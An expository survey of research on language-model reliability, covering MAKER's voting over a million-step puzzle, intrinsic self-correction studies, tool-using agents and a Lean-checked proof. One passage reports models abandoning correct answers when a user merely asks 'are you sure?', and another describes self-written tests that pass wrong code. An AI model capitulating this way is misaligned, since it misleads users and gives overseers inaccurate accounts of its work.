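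| Lead required (k) | Expected wrong decisions, p = 0.99 | Flawless run, p = 0.99 | Flawless run, p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 10,486 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 107 | practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 1.08 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% | over 99.99% |

At p = 0.99, raising the required lead by one makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely. A lead of five would therefore make a task of 100 million steps about as reliable as a lead of four makes a task of one million. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

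The same analysis implies that very small parts are better. If an agent makes m moves at a time, its vote can help an answer win only if all m moves are correct or other agents make exactly the same mistake. The expected cost per move therefore grows in proportion to 1/pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the chance that a single move is correct. At p = 0.99, this factor is 2.7 for blocks of 100 moves and about 23,000 for blocks of 1,000.

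Meyerson and colleagues first measured error rates on random samples of moves and used these to estimate how large a lead each model would need and what a full run would cost. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. The reasoning model o3-mini made fewer errors, but its higher price outweighed that advantage. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was on the order of one in a thousand for replies of normal length, and a lead of k = 3 was enough for a projected 95% chance of a flawless run.

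The full run had no errors and took at least three model calls per move, or about 3.1 million in total. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that their chosen model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. The shortest reply in the first round of voting was 256 tokens long, so that round alone used at least 268 million output tokens.

### What the flawless run depended on

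A few lines of ordinary code would also solve the puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues point out. They say they wanted to test whether models can carry out instructions reliably, separately from whether they can devise a strategy. The researchers supplied the strategy and the split into single moves. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), by Cognizant, the company whose laboratory led the work, also describes MAKER as executing a known plan and presents planning and generating ideas as the next step.

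The puzzle also suits this method unusually well. The next agent needs only the previous move and the current position, whereas the next paragraph of a legal brief may depend on everything before it. Each move has one correct answer in a fixed format, so a program can count votes by exact match.

Finally, the errors have to be nearly independent. In two test runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. But across the full million moves, more had two wrong votes in the first two rounds than independence would predict. Discarding bad replies reduced this number. The error rate jumped to about 10% in replies longer than roughly 700 tokens, where the model was often repeating the same reasoning. In one such reply, it treated a disk as free to move although another lay on top of it, found three legal moves instead of the one described in the instructions, and kept rechecking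 until it hit the token limit.

One move needed 18 votes. In some replies, the model read a pile of disks upside down and moved disk 13 onto a peg whose top disk was actually disk 2. These replies contained the same illegal move but gave the resulting position in two different ways, so their votes were counted separately, which can only have helped the right answer.

As in the bike problem, extra votes only reinforce a mistake that most replies share, and here one wrong move ruins the whole run. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models the problem as a hidden shared failure that raises every voter's error rate. If such a failure affected one move in a thousand and caused most voters to choose wrongly, a run of a million moves would contain about a thousand bad decisions, however many agents voted.

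Models' errors overlap heavily on less mechanical tasks. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three different models judged how prediction-market questions had turned out, and each was right about 82% of the time. A majority vote would have reached about 91% if their errors had been independent. But the errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, and combining the models raised accuracy by about one percentage point.

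### Splitting less regular tasks

Alongside the original MAKER experiment, Meyerson and colleagues first tried having the system find its own way to split a task, in a preliminary test on multiplying large numbers. Agents proposed ways to break a problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the answers. Other agents voted on the proposals, and the system repeated the procedure on each part. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is only a modest step towards open-ended work, because multiplication has a single right answer and well-known ways to break it into parts.

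*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) places MAKER in a broader theory of error correction, in which checks between agents stop mistakes from spreading through a long task. It says MAKER matches the theory only in structure, because the theory assumes that checks never approve a false claim and so does not cover agents that are confidently wrong.

Mathematical proofs are harder to split, because nobody knows in advance which intermediate results will lead to the goal. In *QED* (2026), a system for open problems in mathematics, a model writes a plan whose steps are precise mathematical statements, noting which steps depend on others and which are hardest. Another model writes the complete proof, and verifiers check both the proof and whether it follows the plan. If the proof fails, a "regulator" decides whether to try the same plan again, revise it or start with a new decomposition.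 ADaPT responds to failure by splitting the task further, whereas QED can also discard the original split. QED's reliability depends on the verifiers' judgment, since two correct proofs rarely match word for word.

Operating a phone falls somewhere in between, because each tap has a visible effect. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports 100% on AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in phone apps. A planner divides each task into subtasks, and the agents that carry them out see only the information relevant to their part. The system also verifies its actions and has a separate mechanism for recovering from errors, so the score may not be due to splitting alone.

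Sometimes it is easier to split the checking than the task. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) does this for agents that research a question on the web. One agent summarises what the research agent found at each step, compares the summary with a list of common failures and writes narrow questions, such as whether a particular source supports a particular claim. A second agent looks up the answers. Asking a model to check the whole answer at once would make it redo most of the research, with a similar risk of error. A model still chooses the narrow questions, so an error that none of them covers will get through.

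Splitting a task into steps can use fewer tokens than one long attempt. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) compares the two approaches on difficult competition mathematics. A strong model working directly often needed a limit of more than 20,000 tokens and could still run out. When the work was divided, many problems took two to four steps of at most about 4,000 tokens each, or 8,000 to 16,000 in total. These observations are preliminary, and the saving depends on the number of steps, the overhead of any tools and how soon the process stops. Splitting saves little on easy problems that a model can solve in a few hundred tokens.

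## Can a model find and fix its own mistakes without outside help?

QED rejects a proof when its verifiers find a fault, and ADaPT splits a task when the model reports failure. Both depend on detecting failure. A game or a test can sometimes reveal it, but often the model has only the question and its own answer. Researchers call revision under these conditions intrinsic self-correction, and have argued since 2023 about whether it works.

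### Draft, feedback, revision

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model act as both writer and editor:

1. The model writes a first answer.
2. A program gives the answer back to the model and asks for feedback. Examples in the prompt show feedback that names a particular fault and suggests a particular change.
3. The model writes a new version, with all earlier drafts and feedback in its context.
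4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the feedback says that the answer is good enough, or for at most four rounds.

In one example, the model wrote a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. Its feedback was that the loop was slow and could be replaced with the formula N(N + 1)/2, which the next version used.

Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, revision raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average, though this average mixes different measures. The share of programs that GPT-4 sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. Revised conversation replies won 74.6% of comparisons, and first drafts won 25.4%. This enters the average as a 49-point gain, although 74.6% is only about 25 points above an even split.

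The feedback contributed to these gains. When ChatGPT had to rewrite reviews to reverse their tone, it scored 43.2% with specific feedback, 31.2% with generic feedback and 0% with no feedback. In another test, people preferred the revised answer to all four independent drafts, so having more drafts to choose from doesn't explain the whole effect.

Self-correction helped less with mathematics than with the other tasks. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school word problems rose from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's didn't improve. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its solutions. Gains exceeded five points when an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong.

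### Why reasoning got worse

Other early papers had reported large gains from self-correction on reasoning problems, including about 7 points on GSM8K. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that those experiments had used the answer key to stop revision as soon as the answer was right, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one.

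Huang and colleagues ran the same procedure with and without the answer key. The model answered, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For GPT-4, they tested the version available in August 2023 on 200 questions from each set.

| Model and test | First answer | One round | Two rounds | Up to two rounds with the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
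| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |

The last figure in the table takes little reasoning to reach, because CommonsenseQA has only five options per question. A program that is told its answer is wrong and guesses at random among the other four will be right a quarter of the time. If that guess is also wrong, the next will be right a third of the time. Two rounds of such guessing would raise accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%.

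Without the answer key, the models often changed answers that had been right. In one GSM8K problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that 30 days of yogurt cost $75. When prompted to find problems with this answer, it wrote that it had made a mistake and switched to a wrong answer.

A little arithmetic explains how revision can lower accuracy even when it repairs many errors. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of those right answers that revision spoils, and c the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Accuracy after revision is

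a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

which is higher than a only if

(1 − a)c > af

Revision can make a strong model less accurate even if it rarely spoils a right answer, because most of the model's answers are already right. If a model starts at 95.5% accuracy and revision corrects half of its wrong answers, accuracy improves only if revision spoils less than about 2.4% of the right ones.

GPT-4 did much worse than that. It began with 191 right answers and 9 wrong ones. With the answer key, it corrected 4 of the 9 and could not change any right answers to wrong ones. Without the key, it ended with 178 right answers, so it must have changed at least 13 of the original 191 (6.8%) to wrong ones.

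Solving the inequality for a shows that revision helps only when the model's initial accuracy is below c/(c + f). If c and f stay constant, repeated revision moves accuracy towards this value. The same procedure can therefore raise accuracy on a hard set of questions and lower it on an easy one.

### Detecting, locating and repairing

To correct a mistake deliberately, a model has to detect that the answer is wrong, locate the faulty step and repair it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested locating and repairing separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically and keeping track of objects that people swap. In one solution, the model was sorting four words and dropped "hypochlorite" from its list at the fourth step.

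The models had to name the first wrong step in each solution or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best and was right 52.9% of the time, while GPT-3.5 never got above 15%. The mistakes were not subtle, since people with no special training agreed almost perfectly when they marked the solutions on four of the five tasks.

The models were more likely to flag errors in sound solutions when asked to check more thoroughly. They did this least when they judged the whole solution at once and most when they reasoned about each step in turn. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra judgment adds another chance of a false alarm. For instance, a model that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps would flag an error in 46% of sound twelve-step solutions.

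Fixing mistakes went better than finding them. When a program gave PaLM 2 the location of the first mistake in its own solution, the model rewrote that step and continued from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a random step corrected 5% to 22%, so having the correct location helped.

Revision can make a strong model less accurate even when the mistake has been located correctly. On the swapped-objects task, the procedure corrected 43.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones, some of which had been reached despite a faulty step. Tyen and colleagues calculated that these rates would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%. The break-even point is about 87%.

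The failures of Self-Refine show that models have trouble choosing a fix as well as locating an error. Madaan and colleagues read 35 cases in which revision had not improved a program or a mathematics solution. The feedback pointed to the wrong place in 33% of them and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61%. In the other 6%, the feedback was good but the model carried it out badly.

Most of the models in the locating test were reading another model's work, which may have made the task easier. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) describes a "self-correction blind spot", in which models miss errors in their own text that they correct when the same errors appear in a user's message. Models may therefore know how to correct a mistake but fail to do so in their own work.

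Reasoning models seem to be better at locating errors. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) gave several of them the same test and concluded that they are beginning to identify and reason about their own errors. But the solutions in that test came from PaLM 2, so the models may still have trouble seeing errors in text they wrote themselves.

### Do stronger models make errors that are harder to fix?

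In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and asked each to recheck its wrong answers. The most accurate model corrected the smallest share of its errors, a result Li calls the "accuracy-correction paradox".

| Model | Initial accuracy | Wrong solutions it called wrong | Wrong solutions it repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 57% | 5 of 30 (17%) |
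| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 82% | 45 of 168 (27%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 10% | 43 of 148 (29%) |

Li's explanation is that stronger models make "deeper" errors. About three-quarters of DeepSeek-Chat's errors were misreadings or faulty logic, while 62% of GPT-3.5's were calculation errors. But the models themselves sorted the errors into these types, and a model that misread a problem may not recognise that it did. The pattern could also come from selection, because the problems that a model with 94% accuracy gets wrong are likely to be harder than those that a model with 66% accuracy gets wrong.

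The evidence for the paradox is weak. It depends on 30 errors by one model, and the margins of error for the three models' repair rates overlap. All three models are also old and much less capable than current ones.

If the pattern holds, the inequality is harder for strong models to satisfy, because they have both a higher a and a lower c. DeepSeek-Chat would have to spoil fewer than about 1.1% of its right answers for revision to raise its accuracy, while GPT-3.5 could spoil up to 13.6%. Li tested only wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show how many right ones the models would have spoiled.

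A model can correct an error without detecting it. Claude 3 Haiku identified only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong, but corrected 29% of them when Li told it to recheck them. Solving a problem again sometimes gives the right answer, even if the model detected no error in its first attempt.

Li also asked the models to locate their errors and then gave them these locations as hints. The repair rate fell from 27% to 15% for GPT-3.5 and from 29% to 13% for Claude 3 Haiku. Li reports that hints hurt all three models, but the paper's own figures show DeepSeek-Chat improving from 5 repairs to 8. A wrong location may be worse than none, since it directs the model's attention away from the real mistake.

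### Finding where an error began

Part of the difficulty is that a chain of thought is continuous text, which a program can't easily cut at the right place. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) therefore had models write one step at a time, each containing a single observation, calculation or deduction. In their method, Thought-ICS, the model gives the number of the first faulty step. The program deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from what is left.

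The tests covered eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and everyday knowledge. When the answer key was used to detect errors, correction brought gains of 15% to 31%. Numbered steps helped the models cut their reasoning at or before the first error, which they did in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 67% when they had to quote the faulty passage from unbroken text. A repair was 2.7 times as likely to succeed when no error remained before the cut.

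Those figures rely on a vote among three of Anthropic's Claude models to locate the first error. A cut that comes too early also counts as a success, because it leaves no error behind, even though it discards correct work.

Without the answer key, the gains were much smaller. The models flagged 75.7% of wrong answers but also 25.1% of right ones. The procedure corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong. At those rates, revision would improve accuracy only where initial accuracy is below about 73%. This threshold is rough because the rates are averages over very different models and tests.

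The models also became worse at recognising right answers from one round to the next. Some of this decline is probably a selection effect, because accepted answers leave the loop and the right answers that remain are ones the model did not accept earlier.

An improved version passes the model's reasons for rejecting an answer to the later stages. It did at least as well as Self-Refine for models with 14 billion parameters or more. Samanta and colleagues still consider detecting mistakes the main obstacle.

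An error is hardest to find when it looks reasonable at first and leads to an impossible result only later. In the bike problem, the second stop comes 15 miles before the end of a 60-mile trip. Suppose a model puts that stop at mile 15 instead of mile 45. Nothing looks wrong until the model subtracts the first stop, at mile 20, and gets a distance of −5 miles. A checker that reads forward may flag the subtraction, even though it is correct.

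In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present PRO, a system that checks whether each step follows from what came before and whether it can support the next step. PRO then shortlists up to five suspect steps, rewrites each one and checks whether the inconsistency goes away.

With four models of at least 32 billion parameters, PRO found the first error in 68% to 81% of faulty GSM8K solutions, but in only 27% to 42% of faulty medical ones. With Qwen2.5-32B, one of the four, PRO located 40% of the medical errors, compared with 18% for a single reading of the whole solution. It again raised more false alarms, accepting 71% of sound solutions instead of 99%. The researchers supplied all the solutions, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can find its own errors this way.

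### Telling a model to monitor itself

A prompt can also directly ask a model to monitor its work. In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) told models to plan, monitor and evaluate, following the psychologist Ann Brown's account of how people regulate their thinking. They report a threefold increase in successful self-correction.

That figure comes from a small number of errors. People read solutions by Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, and judged that it improved its answer after 12 of 24 errors with the new prompt and 7 of 43 with the other prompts combined. With an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, it improved its answer after 3 of 12 errors.

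Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy on GSM8K was 91.7% with or without the new prompt. Llama-3-8B, which has no reasoning training, fell from 80.7% to 69.6% with the prompt. Elenjical and colleagues suggest that the required format interfered with its mathematics.

Readers found the Qwen solutions with explicit monitoring, in which the model describes how it checks its work, more trustworthy in 84% of comparisons, even though accuracy had hardly changed.

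### The case that self-correction works

Some researchers think the early experiments failed because of how the review prompts were worded. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argue that a prompt to "find problems" implies that there are some. In their example, GPT-3.5 correctly chose a field when a multiple-choice question asked where you can find a snake in tall grass. When told to find problems with this answer, it reasoned that snakes also live elsewhere and switched to a tropical forest. Given a neutral prompt to verify whether the answer was the most appropriate one, it kept its choice.

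Four models answered six sets of questions at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable token. GPT-4's average accuracy fell from 89.1% to 80.5% with the "find problems" prompt but rose to 89.7% with a neutral one. The other three models also gained about one point each with the neutral prompt.

Temperature matters because a random choice can reverse the model's verdict on its own answer. If the model gives a verdict with probability α at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

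α^(1/T) / (α^(1/T) + (1 − α)^(1/T))

A model that assigns probability 0.8 to "correct" when judging an answer will output "incorrect" 20% of the time at temperature 1, about 6% of the time at 0.5 and never at zero. This is a serious problem for a strong model that must spoil no more than 2% of its right answers. It affected GPT-3.5, which tended to give its verdict before its reasons. Temperature made little difference to GPT-4's verdict, which was largely determined by the reasons it gave first.

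Models can abandon correct answers when someone questions them, even at temperature zero, where they always choose the most probable token. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) used this setting and challenged ten models with follow-ups like the one in the title. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17%. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered accuracy by 7 points, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 23.

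GPT-4 was about three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one (30.3% against 10.4%). But 88.4% of its initial answers were right, so changing right answers lowered its accuracy by about 9 points, while changing wrong ones could have raised it by at most 3.5. Its measured accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

The two sides of the dispute have closer results than their papers' titles suggest. Huang and colleagues also tested a later version of GPT-4 at temperature zero, and with their mildest prompt, self-correction lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 91.5% to 91.0%. Liu and colleagues used the same version, and with their neutral prompt, self-correction raised accuracy from 94.5% to 95.0%. Careful wording of the prompt prevents most of the loss in accuracy, but the gain from self-correction is small.

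That benefit also doesn't have to come from finding errors. Liu and colleagues themselves compare self-correction to a longer chain of thought. When GPT-3.5 answered CommonsenseQA without reasoning first, a revision with reasons raised its score from 75.4% to 75.9%, the same score it got by reasoning before answering.

Voting also seems a better use of the extra computation than revision. A round of revision takes three model calls. With the neutral prompt, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.6% to 77.9%. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a vote over three answers raised a slightly older version's accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%.

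### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

Self-correction is most likely to work when a model can check an answer without solving the problem again. In one Self-Refine task, the model has to write text that includes 20 to 30 given words. Writing it takes some ingenuity, but checking it only means looking for each word. Huang and colleagues also accept that models can judge whether a reply is inappropriate, and that revision can improve style and safety. With a word problem, the only way to check the answer is often to work it out again, and the model may misread the question the same way twice.

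Even on the easier tasks, a better first prompt can help more than revision. In the word-inclusion task, the requirement to use every word was unclear in the original prompt and became clear only in the feedback. With that prompt, revision raised ChatGPT's coverage of the words from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, a later version of ChatGPT covered 81.8% in a single call, and adding the revision steps lowered this to 75.1%.

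In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) found that models have trouble verifying their own solutions to reasoning and planning problems, and that revising without an outside signal often makes the results worse. A plan for a puzzle should be easy to check by following the moves to see whether each is legal and whether the last one reaches the goal. A short program can do this without error, but a model has to write out each position as text and can go wrong at any of them.

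## What do tools add?

A model that cannot reliably check its own work can hand part of the job to a tool, such as a calculator, search engine or code interpreter.

### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a model has written that 400 of 1,400 participants passed a test, and now has to give the percentage. A call to a calculator goes like this:

1. The context already contains a description of the calculator: its name, what it does and what input it takes.
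2. The model writes a request in a fixed format, with the tool's name and the input "400 / 1400". These are tokens like any others, and writing them doesn't calculate anything.
3. The harness recognises the format, stops the model and passes the input to the calculator.
4. The calculator returns 0.29, and the harness adds this to the context.
5. The harness restarts the model, which predicts its next token from the longer text. "29%" is now much more likely than it was before.

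The last step is ordinary next-token prediction with one more item after the bar:

P(next token | text so far, request, result)

A tool's result only changes the probabilities of what the model writes next, so the model can still misread the result or contradict it. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the harness also builds the prompts, tracks the state of the task and repeats the cycle without human help.

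Developers commonly connect tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program called a server gives the harness a list of tools with their descriptions and runs the tools on request. A developer can write one server for a calendar or a database and use it with any harness that follows the standard.

Tools can carry out steps that a language model does badly. They can also check the model's work by returning evidence that contradicts what it has written.

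### Handing over the calculation

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a model write a short Python program for each problem instead of a chain of thought in words. If Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, the program stores the three numbers under descriptive names, multiplies 5 by 3 and subtracts the result from 23. The Python interpreter runs the program to get the answer, so the model doesn't have to work it out.

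OpenAI's Codex model solved 72.0% of GSM8K problems when it wrote programs and 65.6% when it wrote chains of thought. When the researchers replaced one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits, Codex solved 61.2% with programs and 23.1% with chains of thought. In 16 of 25 cases that the researchers read, the chain's reasoning was almost the same with small and large numbers, so arithmetic was probably the main source of error.

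Voting closes much of the gap between chains of thought and programs on ordinary problems. With voting over 40 samples, chains of thought reached 78.0% and programs 80.4%. Presumably many of the errors the interpreter prevented were random slips, which voting also removes.

A Python interpreter can't correct a calculation that the model has set up wrongly. In one problem, a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and gets 6 back from a shop. A model using chain of thought subtracted the returned loaves instead of adding them, and got 200 − 132 − 6 = 62 instead of 74. Python would also have returned 62 for that calculation.

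### Which calls are worth making?

The example of the 400 participants comes from *Toolformer*, by Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023). They trained GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search and a question-answering system. Given a handful of examples per tool, the model helped create its own training text by inserting possible tool calls into ordinary web pages. A program ran all the calls, and a filter kept the ones that made the rest of the page easier to predict.

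The filter uses the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. For the tokens x₀, x₁, x₂, … that follow the call, with some text z placed in front, it is

L(z) = −Σ wₖ log P(xₖ | z, earlier text)

The weights wₖ add up to 1 and fall to zero after five tokens, so a result has to be useful almost immediately. The filter keeps a call only if

min(L(nothing), L(call without result)) − L(call with result) ≥ τ

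where τ is a threshold that the researchers set for each tool. The comparison with an unanswered call matters because a question can itself hint at what comes next. The filter should give credit only for what the tool returned.

On a page about the Nile, the model inserted a call to look up the river's length just before the text gave it as 6,853 kilometres. The call scored 2.08, meaning the answer made the following tokens about eight times as likely on average (with natural logarithms, e²·⁰⁸ ≈ 8). On a medical page containing "85 patients (23%)", the model inserted a call to divide 85 by 23, which scored −0.02.

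A high score shows that a result was predictive, but not necessarily that it was useful. For example, a search for "fast train success" returned an article about a pop song and scored 0.92, higher than a helpful translation of a Portuguese heading.

On three sets of arithmetic word problems, the trained model scored 40.4%, 29.4% and 44.0% with tools, and 14.8%, 6.3% and 15.0% with tool calls switched off. GPT-3, about 25 times larger and without tools, scored 14.0%, 10.0% and 19.8%. Search helped much less, raising the score on a set of trivia questions from 46.7% to 48.8%, while GPT-3 scored 65.9% without it. Schick and colleagues attribute this partly to a crude search engine and partly to the model's inability to rephrase a failed query. The model could make only one call per question. The test setup also started a call whenever the token that opens one was among the model's ten most likely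 next tokens, so these results are weak evidence on whether a model can tell when it needs a tool.

### Searching, reading and searching again

An agent can use the result of one call to decide on the next. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, prompted PaLM to alternate between a thought (a line of free reasoning), an action (a tool call) and an observation (the tool's result). One of the worked examples in their prompt asks for the elevation range of the area into which the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends. An orogeny is an episode of mountain building. In outline, the example runs:

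1. The thought is a plan to look up the orogeny, find the area and then find its elevation. The action is a search for "Colorado orogeny". The observation is a short description that doesn't mention an eastern sector.
2. The next action looks for "eastern sector" on the same page. The observation is that this sector extends into the High Plains.
3. A search for "High Plains" returns a note that the name refers to two different regions.
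4. A search for "High Plains (United States)" returns an elevation of about 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and the agent gives this as its answer.

Unlike a fixed plan, the loop lets the model correct a wrong assumption partway through. The model had planned as if "High Plains" meant one place, and the observation in the third step showed that it could mean more than one.

ReAct's original results were mixed. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages, ReAct got 27.4% of answers exactly right, compared with 29.4% for a chain of thought without search and 33.4% for a vote over 21 chains. On Fever, which asks whether a claim is supported, refuted or undecidable, ReAct scored 60.9%, a chain of thought 56.3% and the vote 60.4%. Combining ReAct with the vote did best. On Fever, using ReAct only when fewer than half of the chains agreed raised accuracy to 64.6%.

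Yao and colleagues read 50 wrong HotpotQA answers each from chain of thought and ReAct. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for chain of thought. Often the ReAct agent got stuck repeating the same thought and action. Searches that returned nothing useful caused another 23% of ReAct's failures.

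ReAct's best-known result is from the household game ALFWorld, where it completed 71% of tasks and an agent that acted without writing thoughts completed 45%. Each figure is for the best of six prompts. Both agents saw what happened after every action, so the comparison measures the value of the thoughts, not of the feedback. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the thoughts explain ReAct's performance. It attributes the performance to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the test tasks, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could lower it.

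### Feedback that can contradict the model

Three methods from 2023 use a tool to check a finished attempt. They differ in what the model gets back.

In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), a model answered a question, searched Google for evidence and revised its answer up to three times. For mathematics, the model wrote a program and received the interpreter's error message or result. The review prompt was "What's the problem with the above answer?", similar to the leading prompts that made models abandon correct answers in the experiments on intrinsic self-correction.

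In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models the results of unit tests, which run a program on a known input and compare its output with the expected one. The models also explained their code line by line before changing it. In one task, they translated C++ programs into Python and could see all ten tests for each program. In another, called MBPP, they wrote short programs from descriptions and could see one of the three tests for each, while the other two stayed hidden for scoring.

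In *Reflexion* (2023), by Shinn, Berman and colleagues, an agent that fails a task writes a note on what went wrong and reads it before its next attempt. The failure signal differed by task. In ALFWorld it was a simple rule that ended an attempt after more than 30 actions or when the same action kept producing the same response. In programming it was unit tests that the model had written itself. On HotpotQA it was the answer key, so those gains are open to the objection Huang and colleagues raised against early self-correction experiments.

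All three groups also ran their method without the tool. The first row of the table gives average F1, which measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the reference answer. The other rows give the percentage of problems solved.

| Method, model and task | First answer | Revised without the tool | Revised with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRITIC, ChatGPT, factual questions | 62.1 | 64.4 | 69.8 |
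| CRITIC, text-davinci-003, GSM8K | 70.1 | 68.3 | 72.2 |
| CRITIC, ChatGPT, GSM8K | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| Self-Debug, GPT-4, C++ to Python | 77.3 | 78.4 | 90.4 |
| Self-Debug, GPT-4, MBPP | 72.8 | 76.4 | 80.6 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4, 50 hard Rust problems | 60 | 52 | 68 |

The tool made a difference in every row, but not always a large one. On GSM8K, ChatGPT gained 4.5 of its 5.7 points without seeing any output from the interpreter. The difference of eight percentage points in the Reflexion row is less certain than it looks, because it amounts to only four problems out of 50. In a fourth condition, the model saw the test results but wrote no note about them, and it stayed at 60%. For these problems, test results didn't help unless the model also worked out how to respond to them.

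Extra attempts don't explain the gain on factual questions. A vote over ten of ChatGPT's answers averaged 64.6 on the same measure, about five points below CRITIC. Gou and colleagues also corrected only the wrong answers, and compared this with writing new answers from scratch and using the answer key to keep the best one. Correction with search results still scored higher, by 3.3 and 4.5 points on the two models. The search results must therefore have helped the models fix errors as well as detect them.

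Feedback also helped more when it was detailed. In the translation task, GPT-4 reached 80.9% when told only that the code was wrong and 88.8% when shown which test had failed and how.

### Why outside feedback escapes the limit

Without outside feedback, revision can make a strong model less accurate, because many of its answers are already right and it may change them to wrong ones. In the translation task, the harness prompted GPT-4 to revise a program only when a test failed. Programs that passed all their tests were left unchanged, so any repair was a gain. The rise from 77.3% to 90.4% means GPT-4 fixed about 58% of its faulty translations. When it revised without running the code, its net gain equaled about 5% of them.

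Rereading its own answer gives a model no new information, but a search result can contain a fact that the model never learned or that has changed since its training. Yao and colleagues give the example of a test question about the size of a hotel that had grown since the question was written. Their method, ReAct, found the new figure, while the test's answer was out of date.

Running code is slightly different, because the program and its input already determine the output, so a perfect reasoner could work it out without a computer. Chen and colleagues tested how close GPT-4 came to this by having it write out, line by line, what its code would do. The 78.4% in the table is from this test. The interpreter supplied a calculation that the model couldn't do reliably itself, rather than a new fact about the world.

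In both cases, the check is useful because it doesn't make the same mistakes as the model. Tests that the model writes for itself lose some of this advantage. In the grocery bill example, where the right total is $57, a model that overlooked the tip could write a program that returns $53 and a test that expects $53, and the program would pass.

### Checking a proof that nobody has read

Proof assistants give the strictest outside feedback available. In Lean, currently the most prominent one, the author writes a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from what came before. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

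On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, places all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function on a single line, and so limits how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that no paper accompanies it because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A person reading one line of the code per second would need more than six months without a break to finish, but the Lean community certified the proof in a day.

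Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. They show how much has to be right besides the proof itself. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) how the community answered them:

- Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? The proof used the version of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where specialists had examined it many times.
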